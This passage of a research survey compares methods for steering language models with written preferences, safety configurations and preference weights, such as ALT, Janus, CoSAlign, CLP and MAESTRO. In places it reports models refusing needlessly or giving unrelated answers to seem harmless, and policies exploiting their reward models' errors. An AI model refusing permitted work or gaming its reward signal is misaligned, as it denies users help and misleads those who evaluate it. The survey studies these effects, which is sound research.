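*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compares words with numbers most directly. Its method, ALT, works like SteerLM but uses short phrases instead of numbers. A reward model or another language model labels the model's answers with these phrases, and the model trains on the labelled answers. In each new round, the model answers with the phrase for the best answers included in its prompt.

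They tested it on three tasks.

- **Toxicity.** They sorted GPT-2's continuations into five groups and labelled them from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". An older method, Quark, labels such groups with new tokens that have no prior meaning. With 25 continuations per prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 1.8% for Quark and 0.4% for ALT.
- **Summaries.** The labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of a model trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. ALT won 50% of the comparisons and Quark 36%.
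- **Dialogue.** GPT-3.5 sorted answers into four categories. One model saw phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful", and another saw SteerLM-style strings such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". The first model's share of answers in the best category rose by 49%. The second became less harmful mainly by refusing or by giving unrelated answers.

The likely reason is that "nontoxic" already means something to a language model, whereas "helpful:2" gets its meaning only during training. But all three models were small and are now old, and a larger one might learn the numbers just as well. The researchers also evaluated only the best label in each set, so the results don't show that words give better control over the levels in between. ALT's labels are four or five fixed phrases, so they are in effect tags made of English words.

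ALT failed to improve a summarization model when the labels were unrestricted comments written by GPT-3.5. After six rounds, the model won only 51% of comparisons against the one it started from. The cause may have been the quality of the comments rather than their length, because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

Luo and colleagues returned to free-form critiques a year later. Their feedback-conditional policy uses the Bayes formula behind target scores, but replaces the score with a critique. In the first stage, the starting model writes answers, reviewers criticise them, and SFT trains the model on each answer with its critique placed before it. In the second stage, the model answers prompts that contain a favourable critique, and training continues on those answers with new critiques of them.

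Wholly favourable critiques may be rare in the first stage. Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it learned from mixed critiques, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one. A model trained on "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" could then respond to "correct and fast". In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat two methods that used scores, rejection sampling and a form of reinforcement learning. Long feedback can therefore work, at least when the aim is a good answer. However, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones.

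### Janus and the Multifaceted Collection

A critique describes an existing answer, but users more often describe themselves and what they want, in many different ways. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, found that open models handled unfamiliar descriptions poorly. They suspected this was because the models had been trained with one generic system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant." To address this, they built the Multifaceted Collection, a dataset with nearly 197,000 different system prompts.

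The researchers built the dataset from a hierarchy of values with four top-level dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They divided these by hand into 18 subdimensions and 107 specific values. Style, for example, includes the subdimension formality, which includes the values "formal" and "informal". GPT-4 Turbo used these as examples to generate three sets of new values suited to each of 65,653 requests, with all four dimensions in every set. It then turned each set into a system prompt and wrote an answer to match.

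One request is for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings. The system prompt describes a mentor whose audience knows basic programming, and it requires several approaches, attention to ethics, and code that the reader can use immediately. The answer gives a one-line function, then a longer version that reports the result in words.

Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on all of these answers by SFT and called the result Janus. They also trained a version with DPO, using pairs of answers to the same request. The preferred answer was written for the system prompt shown, and the rejected answer for a different one. Both came from GPT-4 Turbo, so they differed mainly in how well they fitted the system prompt shown.

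For testing, the researchers took 315 requests from five benchmarks and wrote three new system prompts for each. Human checkers removed the poor ones, leaving 921. Human judges rated Janus better, or both answers good, in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4, so Janus won outright less often than these figures. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers from 1 to 5.

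| Model | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 4.10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus | 4.17 |
| Janus with DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

The grades favour Janus somewhat, because the model that assigned them also wrote Janus's training answers. They also mix an answer's quality with its fit to the description. Three further results suggest that quality accounts for much of the score.

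Training the same base model on generally helpful answers, without system prompts, gave a grade of 3.88. Training it on the tailored answers but hiding the system prompts gave 4.01, and showing them gave 4.17. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from better training answers, without the model learning to read a description. Cutting the dataset to a third lowered the grade only to 4.14. Janus's grade dropped only slightly when the researchers removed the system prompts at test time, even though the benchmark is meant to test whether a model follows them. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that a model can do well on the benchmark without knowing the user's preference.

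Comparing Janus's answers with each other gives better evidence of steering. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, its three answers to the same request averaged 0.23, against 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's answers varied modestly more with the system prompt than the other models' answers did, but the measure doesn't show whether the differences matched the prompts.

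Lee and colleagues included a harmlessness value in every system prompt in the collection as a precaution, because a model that follows any description might also follow a malicious one. On a standard test, Janus produced toxic text less often than Mistral 7B Instruct (a probability of 0.06 against 0.11). But the hand-written values under harmlessness are accuracy, morality and trustworthiness, and a typical one asks for correct grammar or an admission of uncertainty. The training data therefore contain many kinds of harmless answer and almost no examples of trading harmlessness for something else. Janus learned to vary its style and depth, but its results are little evidence of whether written preferences can change how a model balances helpfulness against harmlessness.

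The collection has outlived the model. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, used its preference pairs to train a small add-on that reads the system prompt separately and scores candidate tokens for how well they fit it. The language model itself stays unchanged. At each step, the method takes the model's most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest

model's score + λ₁ · add-on's score + λ₂ · shift,

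where the shift is how much the system prompt raises the token's score compared with a neutral prompt. On the Janus benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as judge, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 3.91 to 4.32. An ordinary model evidently has some unused ability to follow descriptions, although the add-on learned from the same family of data as the test.

### Written safety rules

Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA) deals with the trade-off that Janus avoids. It steers the model with a *safety configuration*, a written description of which risky content the model may and may not produce. Zhang and colleagues intend it for organisations with unusual needs, such as a game studio or a public prosecutor. An authorised person writes the configuration, the model's provider reviews it, and ordinary users get the adapted model without access to the configuration.

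The training method, CoSAlign, starts from eight categories of risk, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. Each training configuration permits or forbids each category, which gives 256 combinations, and ten hand-written templates turn these into 2,560 possible texts. Each request appears with four configurations, chosen so that some permit the request and others don't. GPT-4o and a copy of it with the safety training removed write a range of answers.

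GPT-4o identifies the risks in each answer, and the method adds up penalties: 0.1 for each permitted risk, 3 for each forbidden one, and 1 if the answer doesn't address the request.

| Answer | Nothing permitted | Violence permitted | Violence and privacy violations permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent story | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Violent story with a real person's address | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

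The refusal has the lowest penalty when the configuration permits nothing, and the violent story has the lowest penalty in the other two cases. The same pair of answers therefore gets opposite labels under different configurations, as in MO-ODPO. The small penalty for permitted risks discourages the model from adding violence that the request doesn't need. Training consists of SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on about 122,000 pairs.

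### Measuring obedience to the rules

The *CoSA-Score* is the average of h · f across answers. Here h is an answer's helpfulness score, between 0 and 1, and f is its safety score, which is 1 if the answer follows the configuration and −1 if it doesn't.

For example, a model gives four answers. Two obey the rules and have helpfulness 1.0 and 0.8, one breaks them with helpfulness 0.6, and one is a refusal with helpfulness 0. The model's score is (1.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.3. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that always breaks the rules helpfully scores below 0.

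Even a perfect model usually scores well below 1, because some test requests are only for forbidden content. Under the configuration that permits nothing, 300 of the 400 requests are of this kind, so a model that refused them and answered the other 100 perfectly would score 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight configurations. They had held three of these out of training, which involved weapons, drugs or sexual content. The percentages below are for the five used in training.

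| Model | Seen | Unseen | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.182 | 0.091 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Same, with five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 0.141 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Same, after CoSAlign's SFT stage | 0.238 | 0.189 | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| Same, after all of CoSAlign | 0.408 | 0.293 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.212 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | 0.226 | 0.142 | 51.9% | 24.1% |
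| GPT-4o, after CoSAlign's SFT stage | 0.361 | 0.288 | 55.7% | 13.3% |

All of these models had the configuration in their prompts. CoSAlign and the untrained model both scored lower on unseen configurations than on seen ones, so the unseen requests were probably harder. CoSAlign scored 0.23 higher than the untrained model on seen configurations and 0.20 higher on unseen ones, so most of the improvement carried over to new categories of risk.

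SFT taught the model to help but not when to hold back, and DPO then cut the share of helpful but unsafe answers from 17.2% to 5.2%. Controllable preference optimization showed the same pattern with tags. Updating fewer parameters, by using LoRA in both stages instead of full training, lowered the scores substantially, to 0.280 and 0.192.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its built-in caution, its CoSA-Score fell to 0.226 on seen configurations and 0.142 on unseen ones. The model gave many more permitted answers than before, but helpful answers that broke the rules rose from 0.8% to 24.1%. It could still follow general instructions, as its MT Bench score barely changed, from 9.03 to 8.98. These results count against the objection to this line of work that a strong model would follow written rules if its built-in caution didn't get in the way.

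This suggests that following safety rules is a separate skill. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning that removed refusals also taught the model to comply with any request, whatever the rules in its prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may follow such rules better without special training.

The training configurations only list categories, while real ones contain exceptions like the severed limbs. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second benchmark, CoSApien, with five realistic configurations and 40 requests for each. One is for a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that doesn't allow alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the CoSAlign model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. Based on a human annotator's ratings, the model had a CoSA-Score of 0.597, compared with 0.363 for a comparison model with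 five examples in its prompt. A system in which a person replaced all of the comparison model's unsafe answers with refusals scored 0.580. These are the best results for detailed written rules, but they rest on 200 requests and one person's judgement. About 8% of the answers were still helpful and unsafe.

### Answers that trade places

CoSAlign needs a list of risks and a judge that can detect them. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) replaces these with a rubric, a written guide for grading an answer on one quality. A strong model, the teacher, reads the rubric and writes one answer that should get a low score and another that should get an extremely high one. It also condenses each combination of rubric and score into a system prompt of two or three sentences.

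One rubric grades how unconventional a piece of writing is. The system prompt for a high score asks for fragmented, illogical text, and the one for a low score asks for clear, conventional prose. For a film review, the absurd version is preferred under the first prompt and rejected under the second, and DPO trains the model on both pairs.

Gallego used four rubrics with three levels each (low, moderate and extremely high) and 900 training examples in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the trained models' answers out of 100, and an answer counted as correct if its grade fell in the requested range.

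| Model | Correct level before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 52% | 78% |
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% |

These results help show whether words can set intermediate levels. For Phi-4, the rank correlation between requested and actual levels was already 0.79 before training and rose only to 0.82. The untrained model's actual level usually rose with the requested one, and training mainly helped the model land in the right range. But the ranges were very uneven. "Moderate" covered everything from 40 to 92.5, more than half of the scale, so the test shows control over three broad levels at most. The test prompts also used the same rubrics as the training data, so they don't show whether the models would follow a new one.

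Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, get their reversed pairs from the model's mistakes. Suppose the prompt asks for an answer in exactly two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. Ordinary DPO data would pair this answer with a corrected version and mark the three-bullet answer as rejected. Wang and colleagues keep that pair, then have a teacher model write a new prompt that the three-bullet answer fits. Under the new prompt, the three-bullet answer is marked as preferred and the two-bullet answer as rejected. They exclude answers with factual errors, unsafe content or missing parts, since no legitimate prompt would make those correct.

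They trained Qwen3 4B on 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. Adding the reversed pairs raised the share of new reversed pairs that the model ranked correctly from 6.8% to 62.3%, without harming its ranking under the original prompts. Chance would give 50%, so the 6.8% suggests that training on ordinary pairs alone had taught the model to rank the answers preferred in reversed pairs low under any prompt. In conversations in several languages, instruction-following accuracy by the third turn had also fallen from 69.5% to 66.1% after training on ordinary pairs alone, while training on both kinds raised it to 70.5%.

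Most of the prompts concerned format, language and length, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would teach values. The problem is probably general, because a developer who collects preferences under a single system prompt also produces one-sided data. Even after the fix, the model was wrong in more than a third of the swapped cases.

### What companies offer and what they train

Commercial assistants already let people set preferences in writing when this research was starting. According to Lee and colleagues, by 2024 developers building on models such as Claude, Command R and Mistral's could supply their own system prompts. ChatGPT users could write custom instructions, such as a request for visual aids with every maths problem, and the assistant could also save preferences from earlier conversations.

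A company that offers a box for instructions passes the text to the model, but it may not have trained the model on varied preferences or checked how evenly the answers change. Documented training with system prompts often had a narrower purpose. Lee and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers used system prompts to keep answers consistent, and that the developers of Orca, another open model, used them to draw out step-by-step explanations.

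Zhang and colleagues believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on an *instruction hierarchy*, which teaches a model whose instructions take priority. A model can learn that the system prompt outranks the user without learning how to apply a page of rules and exceptions. With the configuration in its prompt, GPT-4o mini had a CoSA-Score of 0.275 on seen configurations and 0.212 on unseen ones. CoSAlign's SFT stage raised these scores to 0.376 and 0.289. It also made the model break the rules more often, with helpful but unsafe answers rising from 1.3% to 7.0% on seen configurations. The DPO stage had reduced such answers in Llama, but OpenAI's public fine-tuning service did not offer it.

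## Does a prompt steer as well as combining several models?

The model gets the settings described so far as text and has to learn to follow them. A developer can instead use the preference weights to change the model's parameters, as Rewarded Soups does by averaging the parameters of separately trained policies. Researchers have compared the two approaches several times since 2024 and reached conflicting conclusions. The conflict seems to come more from how each group trained its prompted model than from the choice between prompt and parameters.

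### Conditioned Language Policy

Rewarded Soups never trains the averaged models it gives to users. Wang and colleagues at Google designed Conditioned Language Policy (CLP) to train them as well. The developer picks a portion of the model's parameters and keeps one copy of that portion for each objective, while all objectives share the rest. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
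2. Average the copies in proportion to the weights and join the result to the shared parameters, which gives an ordinary language model.
3. Have this model write answers, and score them with the reward models.
4. Update the copies and the shared parameters by reinforcement learning to raise the weighted total.

The correction to each copy is proportional to its objective's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one copy gets a correction four times as large as the other's, so the copies gradually specialise. But every correction comes from answers that an averaged model generated, so the copies also learn to work as a mixture.

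Wang and colleagues tested three versions of CLP. Full-CLP copies all the parameters, so three objectives need three complete models. Attention-CLP copies only the attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the text, and needs about a fifth as much extra memory. Logit-CLP copies only the last layer, which produces the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

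CLP can also mix in some of the starting model's parameters, which lets a user choose how far the answers drift from the starting model's. Full-CLP and attention-CLP controlled this drift about as well as a decoding method that runs two models for every token, and they wrote answers about twice as fast. The prompted models in the comparison didn't offer this control.

### The case against prompting

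The CLP experiments used T5, an older family of Google models, to summarise news articles. One reward model scored whether the article supported the summary, and another scored the summary's quality. The third reward, ROUGE, measured overlap with a reference summary. The factuality reward gives higher scores to short summaries, while the other two give higher scores to longer ones. The prompted model used for comparison was trained with the same reinforcement learning, with reward weights drawn at random. Its prefix repeated each weight five times, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4", because repetition improved control.

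The prompted model and CLP both largely beat Rewarded Soups on the Pareto front. But the prompted model's results bunched together, while those of full-CLP and attention-CLP spread out evenly.

One test article was about Dave Cash, a DJ who had spent fifty years on the radio. The article gave only his surname and also mentioned another DJ, Kenny Everett. With a weight of 0.8 on the factual check and 0.2 on ROUGE, full-CLP wrote that "a radio DJ" had marked the anniversary of his first broadcast. With the weights reversed, it gave more detail but wrongly named him Kenny Cash. The prompted model named him Kenny Cash at all three settings and wrote identical summaries at the two extremes.

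Prompting worked better with larger models and longer training. When the objectives were factual support and quality, a prompted model with 60 million parameters gave nearly the same results at every setting, while the results of one with 770 million varied much more. Full-CLP and attention-CLP were steerable after 10,000 training steps. The prompted model took 60,000 steps to become steerable, and at 90,000 it still covered a smaller range of results than they did.

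Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared summaries of 2,000 articles by the 770-million-parameter models. It picked the more concise summary when the weight on factual support was 0.8, and the better, more comprehensive one when the weight on quality was 0.8. Full-CLP's win rate was 11.6 points higher than the prompted model's, and attention-CLP's was 16.5 points higher. Their leads over Rewarded Soups were only 4.9 and 9.5 points, which suggests that Rewarded Soups did better than prompting here despite its worse front. A likely reason is that the test used only uneven weights, at which a merged model is close to one of its specialists.

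Two features of the experiments put prompting at a disadvantage. First, the main runs lasted 30,000 steps, half of what the prompted model needed to become steerable. A later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, in which CLP again led, lasted only 6,000. Second, all the examples in a training batch had the same weights, because this meant CLP had to average its copies only once per batch. Wang and colleagues kept this arrangement for the prompted model, so it never learned from answers written under different weights in the same update.

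### When separately trained models mix well

It is surprising that Rewarded Soups works, since nobody trains the averaged models. The result behind multi-objective decoding partly explains why it does. Combining the probabilities of perfectly trained specialists gives the best policy for any preference weights, and this combination is an average of the specialists' logits using those weights.

Averaging parameters is the same as averaging logits only if the models share every layer except the last. Logit-CLP meets this condition, so it follows the theory most closely, but it steered worst of the three versions. Its other layers must be the same for every setting, which probably leaves it too little room to change its answers.

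Real specialists are also imperfect, and Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the mixture can lose as a result. The limit grows with the largest ratio between the probabilities that two specialists assign to the same answer, and it becomes infinite if one specialist never writes an answer that the other sometimes writes. They illustrate the problem with a request that has three possible answers.

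| Answer | Scores on the two objectives | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| C | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |

C is the best answer whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.25 and 0.75. A weighted sum can therefore select this compromise, unlike the earlier one that scored 0.45 on both objectives, which no weights would select. But a specialist in the first objective writes only A and a specialist in the second writes only B, so any mixture of the two can produce A or B, but never C. When Wang and colleagues ran this example, CLP found C and Rewarded Soups did not.

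The example leaves out the KL penalty, which would make the result less extreme. Suppose the starting model writes all three answers equally often and β is 0.1. Each perfect specialist then writes C about 8% of the time, and mixing their logits at equal weights gives a policy that writes C 86% of the time. But at β = 0.01, close to the value in the summarisation experiments, a perfect specialist would write C less than once in 50 billion answers. C would never appear in training, so training couldn't accurately set the probability that the mixture depends on.

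This is a reason to train at intermediate weights, and it applies equally to prompts. A prompted model given equal weights during training can also try C and earn the higher reward.

### Other ways to use the weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Bone Soups* that averaging specialists can miss the best compromise even when each specialist is perfect. For example, a model might have two parameters, x and y. One reward is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which peaks at (1, 1). The other is −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², which peaks at (3, −1) and falls off four times as steeply along y. At equal weights the best point is (2, −0.6), because errors in y lower the second reward more than the first. Averaging the peaks gives (2, 0), because the average doesn't account for steepness.

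Bone Soups therefore trains each model on a mixture of rewards. In the example, one model is trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two rewards, and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. The average of their best points is (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right.

The method then converts the user's weights into merging coefficients. With models trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures, a user who wants 60/40 gets 0.75 of the first model plus 0.25 of the second. A user who wants only the first objective gets 1.75 times the first model minus 0.75 times the second, which extrapolates beyond both. With 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures, the coefficients for that second user grow to 3 and −2. This may be why Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed with 60/40 mixtures. Those mixtures are one of the three options that Xie and colleagues choose between.

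Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soups on Llama 2 7B. The only prompted method they included was Rewards-in-Context. Hypervolumes are comparable within each column:

| Method | Helpful–harmless | Helpful–humour | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

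Rewards-in-Context did badly on both assistant tasks. It had the largest hypervolume on summaries, but only 6 of its 11 settings gave results on its front. Xie and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, because the other three methods combine models trained by reinforcement learning, while Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes on labelled answers.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts the user's preference weights inside a LoRA adapter. The adapter's change to each large matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Eight of these numbers are learned in training and stay the same for every user. Each objective adds one more, equal to the user's weight for it times a learned scale, so doubling a weight doubles that objective's contribution. The scale matters because the ordinary singular values were mostly between 0.00001 and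 0.01, far smaller than a typical weight. Every scale that Zhong and colleagues set by hand gave a much worse front than the learned scale did.

Each request needs only a few numbers of its own, so requests with different preference weights could in principle share a batch. This is hard to arrange with merged models.

On BeaverTails with Llama 2, Panacea's hypervolume was 840, against 519 for Rewarded Soups. With the original Llama, Panacea's front beat that of 11 separately trained policies, perhaps because what the model learned at one set of weights helped at others. With ten objectives, including humour, formality and conciseness, the hypervolume was 0.12 for Panacea and 0.01 for Rewarded Soups, but that test measured how well each model predicted sample answers rather than how well it wrote its own. Zhong and colleagues did not compare Panacea with a prompted model.

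*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) is halfway between prompting and changing the model's parameters. It feeds the objectives' weights to small networks that rescale eight learned vectors, which are placed before the request like eight extra tokens. The model therefore receives the weights as part of its input, but not as text. Training draws random weights and minimises the weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses. *HyperDPO*, an earlier version of the work, also added a penalty that pushes the losses to line up with the weights.

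On a 7-billion-parameter model, COS-DPO reached a hypervolume of 0.1689, practically the same as the 0.1687 of separate DPO models, in one eleventh of the training time. Merged DPO models reached 0.1427 and took twice as long as COS-DPO. These hypervolumes are calculated from the models' losses on preference pairs, so they measure how well each model ranked existing answers, which may differ from the quality of what it would write. Ren and colleagues didn't compare COS-DPO with a text-prompted model in this test either.

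### A prompted model that wins

The papers on Bone Soups, Panacea and COS-DPO therefore did not include a prompted model trained by reinforcement learning in their comparisons. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 with MAESTRO, on Llama 2 7B. MAESTRO beat Panacea and the merging methods on BeaverTails, and it matched or exceeded separately trained MORLHF policies. On the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, it stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training.

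The ranking on Reddit summaries depends on the measure. Panacea had the lowest hypervolume. But when Lee and colleagues weighted each result by the preferences requested, Panacea had the highest average, 0.67, and MAESTRO came third with 0.60.

MAESTRO isn't the only prompted model to do well, since MO-ODPO also had a better front than Rewarded Soups.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | How the prompted model learned | Largest model | Main result |
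|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (CLP) | Reinforcement learning, fixed distribution of weights | T5, 3B | CLP steered better than the prompt |
| Xie and colleagues | Fine-tuning on labelled answers | Llama 2, 7B | Merging won on two of three tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Online DPO, fixed distribution of weights | PaLM 2 | The prompt beat Rewarded Soups |
| Lee and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, adaptive distribution of weights | Llama 2, 7B | The prompt won on assistant tasks |

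**Training method** accounts for much of the disagreement about Rewards-in-Context. Lee and colleagues ran it and MAESTRO on the same base model, and both methods take their settings from the prompt. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the hypervolume gap between the two was more than three times the gap between MAESTRO and Bone Soups, the best merging method. The poor result for Rewards-in-Context in the Bone Soups paper is therefore weak evidence against prompts in general. But training method can't explain the CLP result, because that prompted model was also trained with reinforcement learning.

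Model size is a plausible explanation there. A larger model is usually better at using what its prompt says, and the prompted T5 model did spread out more at 770 million parameters than at 60 million. But Wang and colleagues describe it as spreading out and collapsing unpredictably across pairs of rewards and model sizes. Size also can't explain why MO-ODPO collapsed when Lee and colleagues tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model. Short training runs and identical reward weights within each batch may have hurt the prompted T5 model as much as its size did. Wang and colleagues varied size and training time separately, but they used a single set of reward weights in every training batch, so the effect of that choice is unknown.

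**The choice of training weights** matters more when steering through prompts than through parameters. CLP behaved much the same whether training favoured extreme weights or drew all weights equally often, while the prompted T5 model's front changed considerably. MAESTRO's adversary was designed to address this weakness, and removing it made the fronts worse. But Lee and colleagues compared the versions without it only with MAESTRO, so it's unclear whether an ordinary prompted policy would also have beaten merged models.

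**Tuning** is the hardest explanation to rule out. Each group found that its own method did best overall, and Panacea's results changed greatly when another group ran it. In the original paper, Panacea beat Rewarded Soups by a wide margin on BeaverTails with Llama 2. In Lee and colleagues' test, with the same dataset and model family, it lost by 7.7 to 8.8. They tried three learning rates, but had to write their own version of Panacea because they had no code that would run in their setup. They also left out Bone Soups' final step, which pushes the merged model further away from the starting model, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. This was reasonable, but it may have lowered Bone Soups' performance. In MAESTRO's favour, it used the same reinforcement learning settings as the merging methods and stayed ahead of Bone Soups at all three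 learning rates tested.

The T5 results probably apply only to small, briefly trained models, so they don't establish a general limit on prompting. At 7 billion parameters, a prompt can steer at least as well as merging on some tasks, although the best evidence comes from one group and a base model from 2023. Still, CLP, which puts the weights into the parameters, became steerable sooner and worked with more ways of drawing the weights. Both would help a developer who can do only a few trial runs.

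### Using both

A developer can also put the weights in both the prompt and the parameters. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving CLP models the prefix from their prompting experiments. Full-CLP became slightly more steerable when the trade-off was between factual support and ROUGE. The prefix made little difference when the trade-off was between factual support and quality, and it did no harm in either case.

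The gain may be small because the averaged parameters already carry the information in the prefix. This result is weaker evidence about the reverse combination, which starts from a strong prompted model and adds parameters for each objective. Lee and colleagues suggest that parts that let a single model represent more trade-offs would complement MAESTRO's way of choosing training weights, but they did not test any.

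## Does the model deliver what the setting asks for?

Hypervolume measures how good a model's trade-offs are, but users also need the model to make the trade-off they chose. *Adherence* is how closely an answer matches the setting. A model can have a good front but poor adherence. For example, it might combine humour with detail very well but still put jokes in a letter of condolence when the user wants none.

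### A good front with a weak setting

The scores in this table are invented. Two models get the same four pairs of target scores for detail and humour, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Requested (detail, humour) | Flat model | Responsive model |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (3.9, 3.6) | (4.8, 1.2) |
| (4, 2) | (3.8, 3.7) | (3.9, 2.1) |
| (2, 4) | (3.7, 3.8) | (2.2, 3.8) |
| (1, 5) | (3.6, 3.9) | (1.1, 4.7) |

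The flat model has a larger hypervolume than the responsive model (15.2 versus 14.0), although its four results hardly differ. It misses the requested scores by 1.4 points on average, while the responsive model misses by less than 0.2.

Preference weights don't specify a target score, so researchers need other ways to measure whether the model delivers what the setting asks for. Suppose the same results came from setting the weight on detail to 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

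| Measure | Flat model | Responsive model |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product: the weighted total, averaged over settings | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Worst-served preference: the lowest weighted total at any setting | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Preference gap: the highest weighted total minus the lowest | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Monotonic response: pairs of settings in the right order | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The responsive model scores better than the flat model only on the inner product, and only slightly. The flat model does better on the worst-served preference and the gap because it gives everyone the same decent compromise. Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap can mean the policy ignores the preference. Monotonic response ignores distance, so the flat model satisfies it even though its humour rises by only 0.3 points from one end to the other. A developer should therefore check the range of results as well as their order.

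These measures also rank real models differently. On Reddit summaries, Panacea had the highest inner product but the lowest hypervolume. It also had the lowest total at its worst-served setting (−0.62) and the widest gap between its best- and worst-served settings (3.14). Its best-served setting therefore scored about 2.5, which raised the average while users at other settings got poor results. Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap on that task, 1.32, but its inner product was half of Panacea's.

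A developer who uses target scores can correct some mismatches between the scores requested and the scores obtained. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single reward, its scores rose with the scores requested. If a request for 4 reliably yields 3 and a request for 5 yields 4, the interface can send a 5 whenever the user wants a 4. This correction fails where a higher request barely changes the result. Controllable preference optimization, for example, gave almost the same results for helpfulness 4 and 5, so no tag would produce a clear difference at the top of the scale.

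### Rescoring with unseen reward models

Researchers often train and grade a policy with the same reward models, so a policy that exploits those models' mistakes can look steerable. When Lee and colleagues rescored each method's answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that had not been used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. But the Pareto front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, falling well inside the fronts of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

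Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had learned to fit particular reward models instead of the qualities those models are meant to measure. This is plausible, because its tags are those models' scores. It is also a little surprising, because reinforcement learning directly trains a policy to produce outputs that the reward models score highly, which gives it more opportunity to exploit their errors. Rewards-in-Context already had the smallest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the original reward models, so the new scorers explain only part of its poor result.

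The needless refusals, such as the one about yogurt, make the HH-RLHF result harder to interpret. Under the new scorers, the half of every method's front that favoured harmlessness got worse on both objectives. BeaverTails is a cleaner test because its prompts are mostly harmful, so a refusal is often right. Neither test covered humour or summaries. A second reward model can also share the first one's errors.

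Length and repetition can cause such errors. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) used MODPO to train separate policies for different weights on helpfulness and a second objective. Some of the data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. For each of the other three ratings, the more helpful answer scored lower in fewer than 20% of pairs, so one policy should have been able to improve both objectives. Yet at every weight, the trained policies scored below the starting model on the second objective.

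The policies wrote answers of up to about 970 words, and in the worst cases more than 95% of answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, which roughly halved their length. Both scores then rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent conflict between objectives came from repetitive text. A developer who saw only the first set of scores might have added a setting for a trade-off that barely existed.

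### Objectives the model never trained on

Lee and colleagues favour the view that a model trained on prompts such as "80% harmless" learns to act on stated weights in general, rather than learning only those phrases. Their evidence is that a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness still traced most of a front when its prompts named humour and helpfulness instead, and the reverse also worked.

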